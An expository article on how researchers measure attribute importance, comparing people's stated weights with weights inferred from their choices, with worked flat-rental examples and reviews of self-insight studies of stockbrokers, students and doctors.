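# Self-stated attribute importance versus importance inferred from choices

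## Two ways to find out what matters to a person

An attribute's importance is how much one property of an option, such as the price of a car or the survival rate of a treatment, counts when a person judges the option as a whole. Psychologists, market researchers, health economists and decision analysts measure it either by asking people or by inferring it from their choices.

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman looking for a flat what matters to her, and she says that rent and size matter about equally. The interviewer then shows her twenty pairs of flats and asks which one in each pair she would take. She mostly picks the cheaper one, even when it is much smaller. Her answer to the first question gives her stated weights, the importance she assigns to each attribute when asked directly. Her picks give inferred weights, the importance a researcher estimates from her choices or ratings of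 whole options. Here the two disagree. She may not know her own priorities well, or one of the measurements may be poor. The interviewer may also have asked her two different questions, both of which she answered correctly.

### The additive model

Both methods usually rest on the same simple picture of preference, in which a person's liking for an option, its utility U, is a sum over the option's attributes:

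U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … = Σ wₖxₖ

Here xₖ is the option's level on attribute k (such as 900 euros of rent or 60 square metres) and wₖ is the weight of that attribute. Suppose that every extra euro of monthly rent lowers the flat-hunter's utility by 0.01 and every extra square metre raises it by 0.05. A flat of 60 square metres at 900 euros then scores −9 + 3 = −6, and one of 75 square metres at 1,000 euros scores −10 + 3.75 = −6.25, so she prefers the smaller flat by 0.25. Gonzalez (2019) points out in *A Guide to Measuring and Interpreting Attribute Importance* that utility is a relative measure, so a score of −6 is informative only when compared with another score. The weights can also be compared by dividing 0.05 by 0.01, which gives 5, so an extra square metre is worth five euros a month to her.

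The model is compensatory, so enough of one good thing makes up for a lack of another. Many real choices don't work this way. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, conceded that most choices are non-additive, risky or both. They kept the additive form because it approximates more complicated formulas well, and those are often not worth the effort.

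They also took up the awkward finding that the weights may hardly matter. When attributes are unrelated, or when good levels of one tend to go with good levels of another, almost any set of weights puts the options in nearly the same order, even equal or random weights. This finding doesn't apply well to flats. People rule out a flat that is more expensive, smaller and farther from work than another on the list, and among the flats that remain, the cheaper ones tend to be smaller. The attributes are then negatively correlated, and equal weights no longer give satisfactory results.

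The weights also depend on the units, so −0.01 and 0.05 don't show that size matters five times as much as rent. If rent were measured in hundreds of euros, its weight would be −1, though the person's preferences would be the same. To compare attributes, a researcher has to put them on a common scale, often by setting the worst level among the options to 0 and the best to 1. If rents run from 800 to 1,000 euros, going from worst to best saves 200 euros and adds 200 × 0.01 = 2 to utility. If sizes run from 40 to 80 square metres, going from worst to best adds 40 × 0.05 = 2. Both weights are therefore 2 on the common scale. But each weight now depends on the attribute range, the distance between the worst and best levels among the options considered, and this causes much of the trouble with the word "important".

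### Getting weights from direct questions

The trade magazine Quirk's gives typical wordings for market surveys. Respondents rate each attribute from 1 to 10, where 10 means "extremely important", or they rank the attributes or divide 100 points among them.

Ratings are the easiest to collect. Suppose the flat-hunter rates rent 9, size 9, the journey to work 8 and a balcony 4. Dividing each rating by the total of 30 gives weights of 30, 30, 27 and 13 per cent. But nothing stops her from rating everything as important, and then the weights will be nearly equal whatever she later chooses. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy*, doctors rated seven attributes so evenly that each got between 13 and 16 per cent of the total, but the safety of the fetus alone got 71 per cent of the weight inferred from their choices.

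A respondent who ranks attributes must put one above another, but her ranking doesn't show how far apart they are in importance, so the researcher has to supply the distances. One common rule reverses the ranks and divides each by their sum. With four attributes, this gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Another rule divides the reciprocal of each rank by the sum of the reciprocals, which gives 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. John and Edwards saw little reason in theory or evidence to prefer one conversion to another. The researcher's choice of rule can therefore change the top attribute's weight from 0.4 to 0.48 without the respondent knowing.

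When a respondent divides 100 points among the attributes, the points are the weights, so no conversion is needed. Every point she gives to rent leaves one fewer for the other attributes. John and Edwards suspected that this method was biased too. The additive model requires ratios, such as whether rent is two or three times as important as the balcony, and they thought that dividing a fixed total would draw attention to differences instead. Nobody had tested this idea when they wrote. In Ward Edwards's own technique, the respondent judges ratios directly. She gives the least important attribute 10 points and scores each of the others against it, so an attribute three times as important gets 30.

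All these questions mention rent without specifying amounts, whereas swing weighting gives the range for each attribute. The interviewer describes a flat with the worst levels on offer, 40 square metres for 1,000 euros, and asks the respondent which attribute she would most like to move from its worst level to its best. That swing gets 100 points. She then scores the other swings relative to it, and each score divided by the total gives that attribute's weight. With the tastes assumed above, she values a drop in rent from 1,000 to 800 euros as much as a gain in size from 40 to 80 square metres, so both swings get 100 points and each attribute has a weight of 50 per cent.

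Weights alone aren't enough to predict a choice, so in the self-explicated method a researcher also asks how good each level of an attribute is (for example, how much better 60 square metres is than 50). The researcher then combines those answers with the weights into a full model of the person's preferences, without showing her any flats.

### Getting weights from choices

In a discrete choice experiment, the researcher picks the attributes and a few levels for each, composes flats from them, and has the person choose one flat from each of a series of small sets. The researcher doesn't ask how much weight the person gives each attribute. Market researchers treat this as a form of conjoint analysis, their general term for estimating weights from judgments of whole options whose attributes vary by design. Psychologists who study professional judgment more often use policy capturing, in which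 a doctor or a manager rates many described cases and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings.

Choices need one more assumption than ratings do, because people are not perfectly consistent. Show the flat-hunter the same close pair twice and she may pick differently. The standard theory therefore adds a random part to utility, which covers whatever the attributes leave out, and the usual assumption about that random part leads to the logit formula:

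P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

The U in this formula is the part of utility that the attributes account for. When two flats have the same U, the probability of choosing either is one half. For the pair above, with a difference of 0.25, she takes the smaller and cheaper flat 56 per cent of the time. If one flat is 200 euros cheaper and otherwise identical, the difference is 2 and she takes the cheaper flat 88 per cent of the time. To estimate the weights, the software starts with the twenty picks and searches for the weights that would have made them most probable.

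The researcher makes up the flats, even though real listings are plentiful, because larger flats cost more in real listings. If size and rent always rise together, no number of observed choices can show which of them drove the choice. Even a moderate correlation between attributes causes problems. Statisticians have several indices for the importance of a variable in a regression. These agree when the variables are unrelated, but John and Edwards warned that when the variables are correlated, the indices may not even rank the attributes in the same order.

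### The importance formula

The estimated weights still have units, per euro and per square metre, so researchers who want to report what matters convert them into shares. The steps are the ones that Brinkmann, Fricke and colleagues (2022), in *Attributes in stated preference elicitation studies on colorectal cancer screening*, applied to the studies in their review. For each attribute, take the utility of its best level minus the utility of its worst level. Add these differences up over all attributes. Then divide each difference by the sum:

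importance of k = (utility range of k) / (sum of the utility ranges of all attributes)

The utility range of a continuous attribute, like rent, is its weight per unit times the attribute's range. With weights of 0.01 per euro and 0.05 per square metre, rents from 800 to 1,000 euros and sizes from 40 to 80 square metres each have a utility range of 2, so each attribute has 50 per cent of the importance. If some expensive flats are added to the list and rents run up to 1,400 euros, the utility range of rent becomes 600 × 0.01 = 6, the sum becomes 8, and rent has 75 per cent of the importance. The person's preferences haven't changed, since she would still pay five euros more in rent for an extra square metre.

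| Rents on offer (euros) | Utility range of rent | Utility range of size | Importance of rent | Importance of size | Value of one square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 850 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 80% | 5 euros |
| 800 to 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 5 euros |
| 800 to 1,400 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 25% | 5 euros |

This is enough to explain why the flat-hunter said "about equally" and then kept taking the cheaper flat. Her answer and her picks were both right if she answered with the rents of her own neighbourhood in mind, 800 to 1,000 euros, and the interviewer's pairs included flats at 1,400.

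Shares also change when an attribute is added. If the journey to work is added with a utility range of 4, rent and size, with ranges of 2 each, drop from 50 to 25 per cent each, although the ratio between them stays the same. Gonzalez therefore distinguishes these shares, which depend on every attribute change in the comparison, from importance relative to a single reference change, such as one euro of rent. The five euros per square metre is the second kind, and it is the same in every row of the table. Gonzalez also warns against comparing the shares of two groups unless both refer to the same changes in the attributes. For example, the shares can't show that older patients care more about side effects than younger ones if the two groups saw different side effects.

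Applying a weight chosen for one range of values to scores based on another range can produce absurd advice. In *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Monat (2009) describes a car buyer who puts 70 per cent of the weight on price and 10 per cent each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on the shortlist cost 15,900, 16,000 and 16,100 dollars. If an analyst scores each attribute from 0 for the worst car to 10 for the best, a difference of 200 dollars becomes the full ten points, and the cheapest car wins easily even though the most expensive one is better on everything else. If the analyst reduces the weight of price from 70 to 18 per cent to fit the narrow range, the most expensive car comes out far ahead.

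The textbook remedy is to adjust the weight in this way, but it works only if people adjust their answers to the range. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that they failed to do so when giving direct importance weights. Monat would rather leave people's weights alone and change the scale, so that 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best prices the buyer can imagine instead of the worst and best on the shortlist. Either remedy makes the weight and the scale refer to the same range. Monat's uses the answer people naturally give, but it requires the buyer to have a clear idea of the ends of the scale.

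### What "important" can mean

Running water matters a great deal to anyone who rents a flat, but it does not affect which flat the person in the example takes, because every flat on her list has it. If someone asks her what she is looking for, she will not mention it. She may well mention light, because the flat she saw yesterday was dark. So the answer to "is running water important to you?" depends on whether the question is about what she values in general, how much the differences among these flats affect her choice, or what comes to mind first.

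Survey respondents have to guess which meaning of "importance" the interviewer has in mind. *The Meaning of "Importance"*, an article in the trade magazine Boating Industry, describes three hypothetical boat buyers who rate how important quality was in their purchase. The first gives it 5 out of 5 because quality is a good thing in a boat. The second gives it 1 because all the boats they considered were equally well made, so quality didn't affect the choice. The third gives it 4, having rejected the best boat because it cost too much. The three buyers could have identical tastes, but a survey that averaged their ratings would be combining answers to different questions.

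Respondents can reasonably take a question about importance to be about their preferences in general. William Goldstein studied graduate students judging apartments with wide and narrow ranges of rent. By Monat's account, he speculated that people may prefer to speak of importance in general because it tells others about the structure of their preferences without limiting the description to one shortlist. "Rent matters a lot to me" is more useful to a friend helping with the search than to a statistician who wants the effect of a 200-euro difference.

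Researchers disagree about what "weight" means. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, compared five schools of judgment research and found that they were nearly unanimous on the dictionary definition but disagreed on almost everything else. In the regression tradition, the range of the options affects the weight. In Norman Anderson's information integration theory, it affects the value of each level but not the weight. The strictest decision theorists avoid the word "weight" altogether. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa called theirs "scaling constants" and warned against reading them as relative importance. Two researchers could therefore study the same person and report different weights without either having made an error. Shanteau concluded that no school had a pure measure of importance and that each should at least use its own name for what it measured.

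In *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007) reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring importance and found that they lacked validity. They attributed much of this to importance having several dimensions, with different methods capturing different ones. When they grouped the methods by intended dimension, methods in the same group agreed and methods in different groups diverged, as expected. This re-analysis used published studies, so it is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, but it changes how to interpret a gap between stated and inferred weights. Someone's answer to "how important is rent?" reflects its general value to them, while rent's share in the importance formula reflects the effect of a particular range of rents, so a difference between the two may have nothing to do with the person's self-knowledge.

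### How inferred weights go wrong

Weights inferred from someone's choices are estimates too, not the true values that stated weights try to match. Shanteau holds that they are only as good as the theory that produced them. The first assumption that can fail is the additive model.

Suppose the flat-hunter never takes a flat above 1,000 euros and, within that limit, always takes the largest. If she is shown flats from 800 to 1,000 euros, her choices depend only on size, so the estimate for rent is zero. If the flats go up to 1,400 euros, rent looks decisive. Neither estimate describes how she chooses, but her saying "I can't go above a thousand" would have. Decision analysts know such rules well. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2024) lists lexicographic methods, in which a lesser attribute matters only when options tie on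 a greater one, as an alternative to compensatory methods. It also mentions using absolute minimums to screen out options before weighing the rest. An additive model often fits the choices of people who follow such rules tolerably well, so a good fit is weak evidence that they were adding up the values of different attributes.

The task also changes the weights. In a matching task, the researcher describes two flats, leaves the rent of one blank, and asks which rent would make them equally attractive. The answers imply a trade-off between rent and size, which should be the same as the one implied by choices. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* addresses a well-known exception, the prominence effect, in which people favour the option that is better on the most prominent attribute more when choosing than when matching. The paper proposes that choosing means finding a difference between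 options while matching means making them equal, and that people rely more on the prominent attribute when they need a difference. Whatever its cause, the effect shows that two ways of inferring weights can disagree with each other, even before either is compared with stated weights.

The design of a choice experiment also affects how important an attribute appears. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on discrete choice experiments, cites findings that an attribute gains importance when the researcher gives it more levels. Rent would look more important with five different rents between 800 and 1,000 euros than with two over the same range. Leaving out attributes also affects the results. If the descriptions don't mention noise, a respondent may suspect that the cheap flat is on a main road and reject it, and the estimate will make her look indifferent to rent.

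The number of choices a person can make also limits what researchers can infer. Four attributes with four levels each make 256 possible flats, and nobody will judge them all. Twenty picks from pairs contain little information about one person's four weights, so researchers commonly pool respondents. One approach, hierarchical Bayes, estimates each person's weights together with the spread of weights across the group. This pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group's average, so a person's inferred weights depend partly on other people's choices. *Factors influencing oncologists' decisions for germline BRCA testing and adjuvant therapy selection* used this method to estimate what mattered to cancer doctors. Simpler pooling reports only the group's average weights, which may not describe any of its members. If half of a group looks only at rent and the other half only at size, the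 average may suggest that people balance the two when none of them do.

Last, the inferred weights depend partly on how consistently the person chooses. A more consistent chooser has larger weights in the logit formula. Doubling both weights in the example raises the 56 per cent to 62, but leaves the five euros per square metre and the importance shares unchanged. In this respect, shares are safer to compare between people than raw weights, but noise still affects them. A utility range can't be negative, so an attribute that the person ignores completely will still show some range by chance, which reduces the other attributes' shares. The chance gap between the highest and lowest estimates grows with the number of levels, which may be part of why extra levels raise importance. Noise also limits how well stated and inferred weights can agree, whether the researcher correlates them across attributes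 for one person or across people for one attribute.

### Weights in a reward function

Designers of AI systems that learn a reward function, the formula a system uses to score outcomes, face the same choice of methods. The formula is often a weighted sum of features, the usual word for attributes in this setting. The system can ask its user how much each feature matters or infer the weights from the user's choices, and errors in the weights lead to errors in what the system does. Suppose the flat-hunter has an AI assistant search for her and tells it that rent and size matter equally, which is true for rents between 800 and 1,000 euros. The assistant rescales each feature from worst to best over the current listings, where rents run up to 1,400 euros, and gives each half the weight. A difference of 600 euros in rent now counts as much as a difference of 40 square metres in size, so the assistant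 will accept 15 euros more in monthly rent for each extra square metre, which is worth only 5 euros to her. Estimating the weights per euro and per square metre from her choices would avoid this mistake. But if she has a ceiling of 1,000 euros, the assistant could not learn about it from choices among flats that all cost less than that.

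## Judges and doctors describing how they judge

Some of the first researchers to measure a gap between stated and inferred weights were studying experts. By the 1960s, psychologists had found that doctors and clinical psychologists often disagreed with one another and were often wrong, and they wanted to know how these experts reached their judgments. Asking them didn't help much. Slovic (1968) repeats a story in *Analyzing the Expert Judge* about a famous radiologist who, when asked why he thought a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour, answered that it looked like one. Other experts listed dozens of attributes, with an elaborate reason for each. Students could learn little from either answer, and Slovic warned that the long list might not describe what the expert did.

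Researchers can use policy capturing to check how accurately people describe their own judging. They infer weights from a judge's ratings and compare them with the weights the judge states. In this literature, a "judge" is anyone who makes the judgments, and "self-insight" is the degree to which the two sets of weights match. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) lists loan officers, literary critics and trout hatchery employees among the people whose policies researchers had captured, along with US senators, whose votes they had also predicted.

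### Two stockbrokers and 128 companies

Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, studied two young stockbrokers with about three years' experience each. He asked one of them, Broker A, to pick the fewest attributes he would be comfortable basing a recommendation on. Broker A picked eleven from Standard & Poor's company reports. The eleven included the dividend yield, the company's near-term prospects, the price-to-earnings ratio, and three trends that brokers read from charts of price and trading volume.

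Each attribute had two levels, such as high and low or up and down. Using every combination would have produced 2¹¹ = 2,048 imaginary companies, so Slovic used 128, chosen so that the attributes were uncorrelated. The brokers took the descriptions home and rated each company from 1, a strong recommendation not to buy, to 9, a strong recommendation to buy. The task took each broker nine or ten hours over three weeks.

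In a balanced design like this, an attribute's effect is the difference between two average ratings. Broker A gave companies with good near-term prospects an average rating of 6.70 and those with poor prospects 4.53, so the effect was 2.17 points. The yearly trend in earnings moved his ratings by only 0.11 points, but it moved Broker B's by 2.11, more than any other attribute. Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone who picked stocks in much the same way, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

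The effect of some attributes depended on others, so a single weight can't describe it. A high dividend yield raised Broker A's rating by about half a point when the company's profit margin was falling and lowered it by about 0.3 points when the margin was rising. These effects nearly cancel out, so the average effect of yield was just 0.11. When Slovic showed him a graph of this, Broker A explained that a good dividend makes up for poor earnings, but a company with a promising future doesn't usually pay a large one. A regression that included only average effects would have given yield almost no weight, and Broker A would have looked mistaken if he called it important.

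After the ratings, each broker divided 100 points among the eleven attributes according to how much he felt each had determined his judgments. Slovic compared the answers with two indices of importance, both of which included the combined effects. One index added up the sizes of an attribute's effects in rating points. The other used the share of the variance in the ratings that the attribute explained, which depends on the square of the effect. The effects that Slovic published for Broker A give the following percentages:

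| Attribute | Importance by size of effect | Importance by variance |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term prospects | 17% | 38% |
| Price-earnings ratio | 13% | 22% |
| Quarterly earnings trend | 12% | 18% |
| Support trend (recent low prices) | 17% | 7% |
| Resistance trend (recent high prices) | 12% | 5% |
| Sales volume trend | 10% | 4% |
| The other five together | 19% | 6% |

Broker A's stated weights were extremely close to the index based on size of effect. Broker B's were less close, and both brokers' stated weights were far from the index based on variance, which squares the effects. A researcher using the same 128 ratings and the same 100 points could therefore conclude that Broker A understood his own judgments very well or rather badly, depending on which index they used.

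Slovic preferred the size of the effect, partly because he thought expert judges ought to have some insight into their own weights. They may, but a test of self-insight can't assume it. A better reason is that a broker who says one attribute matters twice as much as another probably means that it moves his rating twice as far, and is unlikely to be thinking of squared effects.

Two brokers are too few to show how much self-insight stockbrokers have in general, and Slovic did not claim otherwise. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman reported a later experiment in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* and asked readers to treat it as an illustration of the method.

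### Too much credit for minor attributes

In 1971 Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the studies that had compared judges' stated weights with the weights inferred from their judgments. They reported serious discrepancies. Judges tended to overstate the importance of minor attributes and understate how much they relied on the few that largely determined their judgments. For example, a judge might say he carefully balanced ten attributes when three would predict nearly all of his ratings.

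The simplest reading is that the experts thought their judgments were more complex than they were, but the choice of index can produce the same pattern even when the judge makes no error. For Broker A, near-term prospects had about five times the effect of the past year's performance (2.17 points against 0.43). The variance index squares these effects, which makes the ratio about 25 to one. A broker who correctly reported five to one would therefore appear to greatly overstate the importance of the past year's performance.

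Statistical tests can also miss attributes that a judge uses. Five of the eleven attributes that Broker A had picked as essential showed no statistically significant average effect. Four of those five had significant effects in combination with other attributes, so only the number of shares outstanding had no detectable influence. The smallest significant average effect for Broker A was 0.36 points, while one of 0.23 was not significant. With fewer than 128 cases, larger effects would also have missed significance, and a researcher who counted only the significant attributes would have concluded that the judge used very few.

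John and Edwards concluded in their 1978 review that Slovic and Lichtenstein's verdict was no longer justifiable, if it ever had been. They cited many newer studies in which stated and statistical weights agreed well. Some of that agreement may have come from a lenient test. Researchers often use each set of weights to score the same options and then correlate the scores, but when the attributes are positively correlated, almost any weights produce highly correlated scores. John and Edwards themselves made this criticism of a 1978 experiment by Neal Schmitt that supported their conclusion.

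### Explanations from shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may describe their own judgments badly because they have little or no direct access to the mental processes that lead from a stimulus to a response. On their account, a shopper who is asked why she chose a coat considers what would plausibly lead a person to choose it, using theories she shares with the people around her, and reports the answer as her own reason. Her explanation may well be right, but only if the shared theory happens to fit her case.

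In their best-known experiment, the researchers pretended to carry out a consumer survey in a shop and asked passers-by to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by four to one, according to *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, a popular account of the research. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

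The stocking experiment shows convincingly that a cause can affect people's choices without their knowing it. It is weaker evidence about stated weights, because an expert describing a judgment has to say how much each of several real differences counted, and the stockings were identical. The preference for the right-hand side was also found across the group as a whole. Some of the people who took the right-most pair would have taken it wherever it lay, and they were correct to deny that its position influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* still attracts such objections. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that sceptical readings of the experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to be about.

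Critics in psychology complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report, and that several of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. One of these studies was by Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, and a reanalysis of it showed clear evidence that people did have access to the causes of their judgments. Slovic and colleagues, who had seen an early draft of Nisbett and Wilson's argument, called it important but possibly overstated. Researchers who asked people to think aloud while choosing had often checked what people said against other data, such as the information people looked up.

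Nisbett and Wilson accepted Slovic and Lichtenstein's review as fair, but it found some agreement between experts' stated and inferred weights, which they had to explain. They suggested that doctors and stockbrokers were remembering rules they had learned in training. If so, these experts could have given accurate weights before seeing any cases, and the agreement would not be evidence of introspection.

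This distinction hardly matters to someone who only needs the weights. A doctor who follows a guideline and recites it when asked has reported her weights accurately. It matters when her practice departs from the guideline, because she would still recite it. Shared theories can also shape the judgments themselves. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, misleading labels on attributes caused people to make errors even though they had adequate statistical information about how well each attribute predicted the outcome. If people use the same theory to judge and to explain their judgments, their stated weights will be right.

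### Teaching people what to weigh

To test the idea about remembered rules, a researcher can teach people a policy without ever putting it into words. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, did this with 17 students, who learned to price imaginary diamonds. In the first experiment, nine students saw 100 diamonds on a screen, each with a score from 0 to 10 on cut, colour, clarity and carat (a measure of weight). They guessed each price and then saw the true one. The computer calculated it from this formula, with some random error added:

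price = 500 + 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat

The students guessed the diamonds' prices without ever seeing the formula. After the last diamond, they ranked the four attributes by importance and said how many times more important each was than the least important one. John and Edwards scored the diamonds using weights based on these answers, then compared the results with scores from the true weights, which were estimated from the prices. The median correlation was 0.94 for both rankings and ratios. It was 0.97 for weights estimated from the students' own price guesses and would have been 0.76 for equal weights.

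Six of the nine students could describe their weights well. The other three had learned to price the diamonds, but their stated weights matched neither the true formula nor their own guesses. All three ranked cut first, although carat counted twice as much. John and Edwards considered whether these students were repeating a common belief about real diamonds. If so, the students made the error that Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts, although John and Edwards offered the experiment as evidence against that theory.

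The relative importance of two attributes also depends on the index used to measure it. In the formula, carat has twice the weight of cut, 400 to 200. But when John and Edwards divided up the explained variance in the 100 prices, they attributed 0.75 to carat and 0.17 to cut, a ratio of more than four to one. By that measure, a student who gave the correct answer, two to one, would be overstating the importance of cut.

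The other eight students learned formulas from diamonds in which some attributes were correlated. Four saw diamonds whose colour and clarity rose together, and all four could report the weights they gave each attribute. The other four saw diamonds in which good levels of one attribute tended to come with bad levels of another. Only two of them learned the prices at all, and one of those two described the weights badly. The sample is very small, but the result is discouraging because real choices usually involve such trade-offs. It is also unclear how closely an hour of training with immediate feedback resembles years of medical practice, in which feedback is often late or missing. Later experiments with this kind of training suggested that explicit beliefs and implicit learning both influence judgment, so people may be able to report only part of what influences their judgments.

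### Recognising one's own policy

People can know how they weigh information without being able to put it into numbers, just as most can find a friend in a crowd but would have trouble describing the friend's face to a stranger. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), which followed up their 1989 note, Reilly and Doherty used regression to infer people's judgment policies, then later showed each person their own policy mixed in with other people's. Even people who had described their weights poorly recognized their own policy far more often than expected by chance.

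If twenty people each guess from an array of twenty policies, one will be right on average, and four or more will be right less than 2 per cent of the time. So a recognition test can detect a fairly modest amount of knowledge.

The following made-up example shows how someone can fail at description and succeed at recognition. A doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug on the basis of four attributes of the patient:

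| | Blood pressure | Age | Smoking | Family history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's stated weights | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| The doctor's inferred weights | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| First colleague's inferred weights | 10 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Second colleague's inferred weights | 0 | 10 | 20 | 70 |

The doctor understates her reliance on blood pressure by 30 points and overstates her reliance on everything else, as one would expect from Slovic and Lichtenstein's review. But her inferred weights are still closer to her description than either colleague's are, so she would correctly identify her own if she picked the closest match. Her within-person correlation, computed between her stated and inferred weights across the four attributes, is also high, at 0.91, but this measure does not reflect that her stated weights are too even. Researchers could therefore judge her self-insight to be good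 if they used the correlation, or poor if they compared the weights themselves.

Recognising her own policy is easier for a doctor than describing it. To state her weights, she has to think of every attribute, turn a feeling about each into a number, and mean the same thing by "important" as the researcher does. To recognise the policy, she only has to see that it matches how she judges. If she can do that, her description was poor at least partly because she had trouble expressing her policy.

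Recognition is also a harder test of the theory of shared explanations. If doctors knew only what everyone believes a good doctor should consider, they would all tend to pick the same policy from the array, and few would be right. To find her own, a doctor must know how she differs from her colleagues. She may have learned this from her behavior rather than by observing her own thinking. For example, she may have noticed over the years that she prescribes for smokers more readily than they do, as a nurse in the same practice could.

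But people can recognise their own policy without knowing its weights. The doctor in the example could pick hers out because it is the only one that gives blood pressure the most weight, even if she doesn't know whether that weight is 40 or 70 per cent. The test is also harder when the people taking it judge alike, because several of the policies on the sheet would fit each of them.

### What family doctors know about their prescribing

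In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), Harries and colleagues tested whether 32 British family doctors could recognise their own prescribing policies among those of their contemporaries. Some policies came from statistical analysis of the doctors' decisions and others from what the doctors had said about themselves. The doctors were no better at identifying their own stated policies than the statistical ones.

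This result is surprising if people know their theories about themselves well and their behaviour badly. The doctors should then have recognised the policies they had stated much more easily than those derived by regression. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors understand their own practice clearly but struggle to put it into numbers, since they should then have recognised the regression policies more easily. On this evidence, recognition gives little reason to prefer either set of weights as the truer picture of what a doctor knows.

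In a second study, researchers recorded which pieces of information 30 family doctors selected while making decisions about prescriptions. The doctors' selections resembled their ratings of how much each piece of information influenced them, but not the weights that the researchers inferred from the decisions. Harries and colleagues suggested that doctors know how much they attend to each piece of information, rather than how much it influences their decisions.

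Doctors can easily pay attention to an attribute that has little effect on their decisions. A doctor may look up every patient's age and yet prescribe the same drug to nearly all of them. If asked about age, she remembers looking and says that it matters. This would explain why judges overstate the importance of minor attributes. It might also explain how doctors recognize their own policies in an array, because those who attend to different attributes could look for the ones they always or never check. If this suggestion is right, a doctor's stated weights fairly reflect what she looks at but are a poor guide to what would change her decision.

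### Wanting to look good

People may also know their weights and prefer not to state them. A doctor who prescribes more readily when a patient is insistent has a reason to understate this and to overstate her use of the test results she was taught to rely on. A doctor who wants to look thorough could be uncomfortable saying that a patient's family history counts for nothing. She would then give a few points to every respectable attribute, leaving fewer for those that matter most. Both motives would produce the pattern in Slovic and Lichtenstein's review even if people knew their own weights.

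The studies of brokers and family doctors are a poor test of whether people misstate what matters to them in order to look good. Broker A had defended each of his eleven attributes with an elaborate rationale before rating any companies, so he might have been embarrassed to give some of them no points, but he could equally have believed what he said. The family doctors did select the information that they rated as influential, so they were less likely to be only trying to impress. The three students who misjudged the diamonds had no obvious reason to flatter themselves by naming cut. Embarrassment is more plausible in the stocking experiment, since few people would want to tell a stranger that they chose a pair because it was on the right.

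Asking people anonymously could separate the two explanations. If they are hiding what they know, their stated weights should move closer to their inferred weights, especially for embarrassing attributes. If they don't know, anonymity should make little difference. Inferred weights need the same scrutiny, because a doctor who knows that a researcher will read her decisions may follow guidelines for hypothetical patients but treat her real patients differently. Her stated and inferred weights would then match without reflecting how she practises.

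### Two reconstructions

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that every test of this kind compares two reconstructions. The researcher uses statistics to infer the judge's policy from the judgments, and the judge tries to describe the same policy. When the results differ, either reconstruction may be wrong, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the judge lacks self-insight.

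Tim Rakow was commenting on Ben Newell and David Shanks's review of unconscious influences on decisions, which set out criteria for testing what people are aware of. One criterion, relevance, requires the question to be about the information that drove the behaviour. Asking Broker A for a single weight for dividend yield fails this criterion because his ratings depended on yield in combination with the profit margin. Another criterion, sensitivity, requires the test to detect whatever the person does know. Asking for points out of 100 fails this one if people who can't answer accurately still recognise their own policy.

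Regression weights are harder to interpret when a judge is inconsistent. Slovic and colleagues describe research in which people knew the correct rule for combining attributes but still had trouble applying it from case to case. The psychologists compared judgment to a motor skill, since a tennis player can know where she wants the ball to go and still miss. A doctor's stated weights may accurately describe the rule she is trying to follow, even if they differ from the regression weights, which also reflect her lapses.

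Statisticians can calculate how far noise lowers the agreement between stated and inferred weights. They call a measurement's agreement with a repeat of itself its reliability, and under the standard assumption that the errors on the two sides are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of inferred weights)

With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, a judge whose stated and inferred weights truly correlate at 1 would show a correlation of only about 0.75. Newer tests that use choice models, such as studies of parents choosing schools, have the same limit. To find out how much of a gap is noise, a researcher has to ask for the weights twice and show some of the cases twice. Slovic could estimate the noise in each effect from the ratings, but each broker divided his 100 points only once, so he could not tell how much of Broker B's mismatch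 would have remained on a second try.

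## Predicting which job people take

Market researchers have mostly asked whether stated or inferred weights better predict what a person will choose later, which is a more practical question than whether people have self-insight. They can check a forecast against the later choice, however they define "importance".

In the 1970s, researchers knew little about whether conjoint models could predict real future choices, according to Montgomery and Wittink's *Predictive Validity of Alternative Aggregation Schemes in Conjoint Analysis*. The few existing tests had used choices that people made before or during the data collection. Students finishing a master's degree in business administration (MBA) are good subjects for testing such predictions because they care a great deal about their first job and many have several offers.

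Early in the winter term, MBA students at Stanford did a conjoint task covering eight attributes: pay, location, business travel, chances of promotion, the company's growth, the type of work, intellectual challenge and the people in the company. The researchers estimated each student's utilities and predicted which job offer the student would accept in May. Montgomery and Ramus (2007), in *Including Corporate Social Responsibility, Environmental Sustainability, and Ethics*, report that the percentage of correct predictions, called the hit rate, was 68 per cent in one study and 63 per cent in another, whereas guessing would have been right less than 30 per cent of the time. In a study in the 1980s, the hit rate was again 63 per cent at Stanford and about 81 per cent at London Business School.

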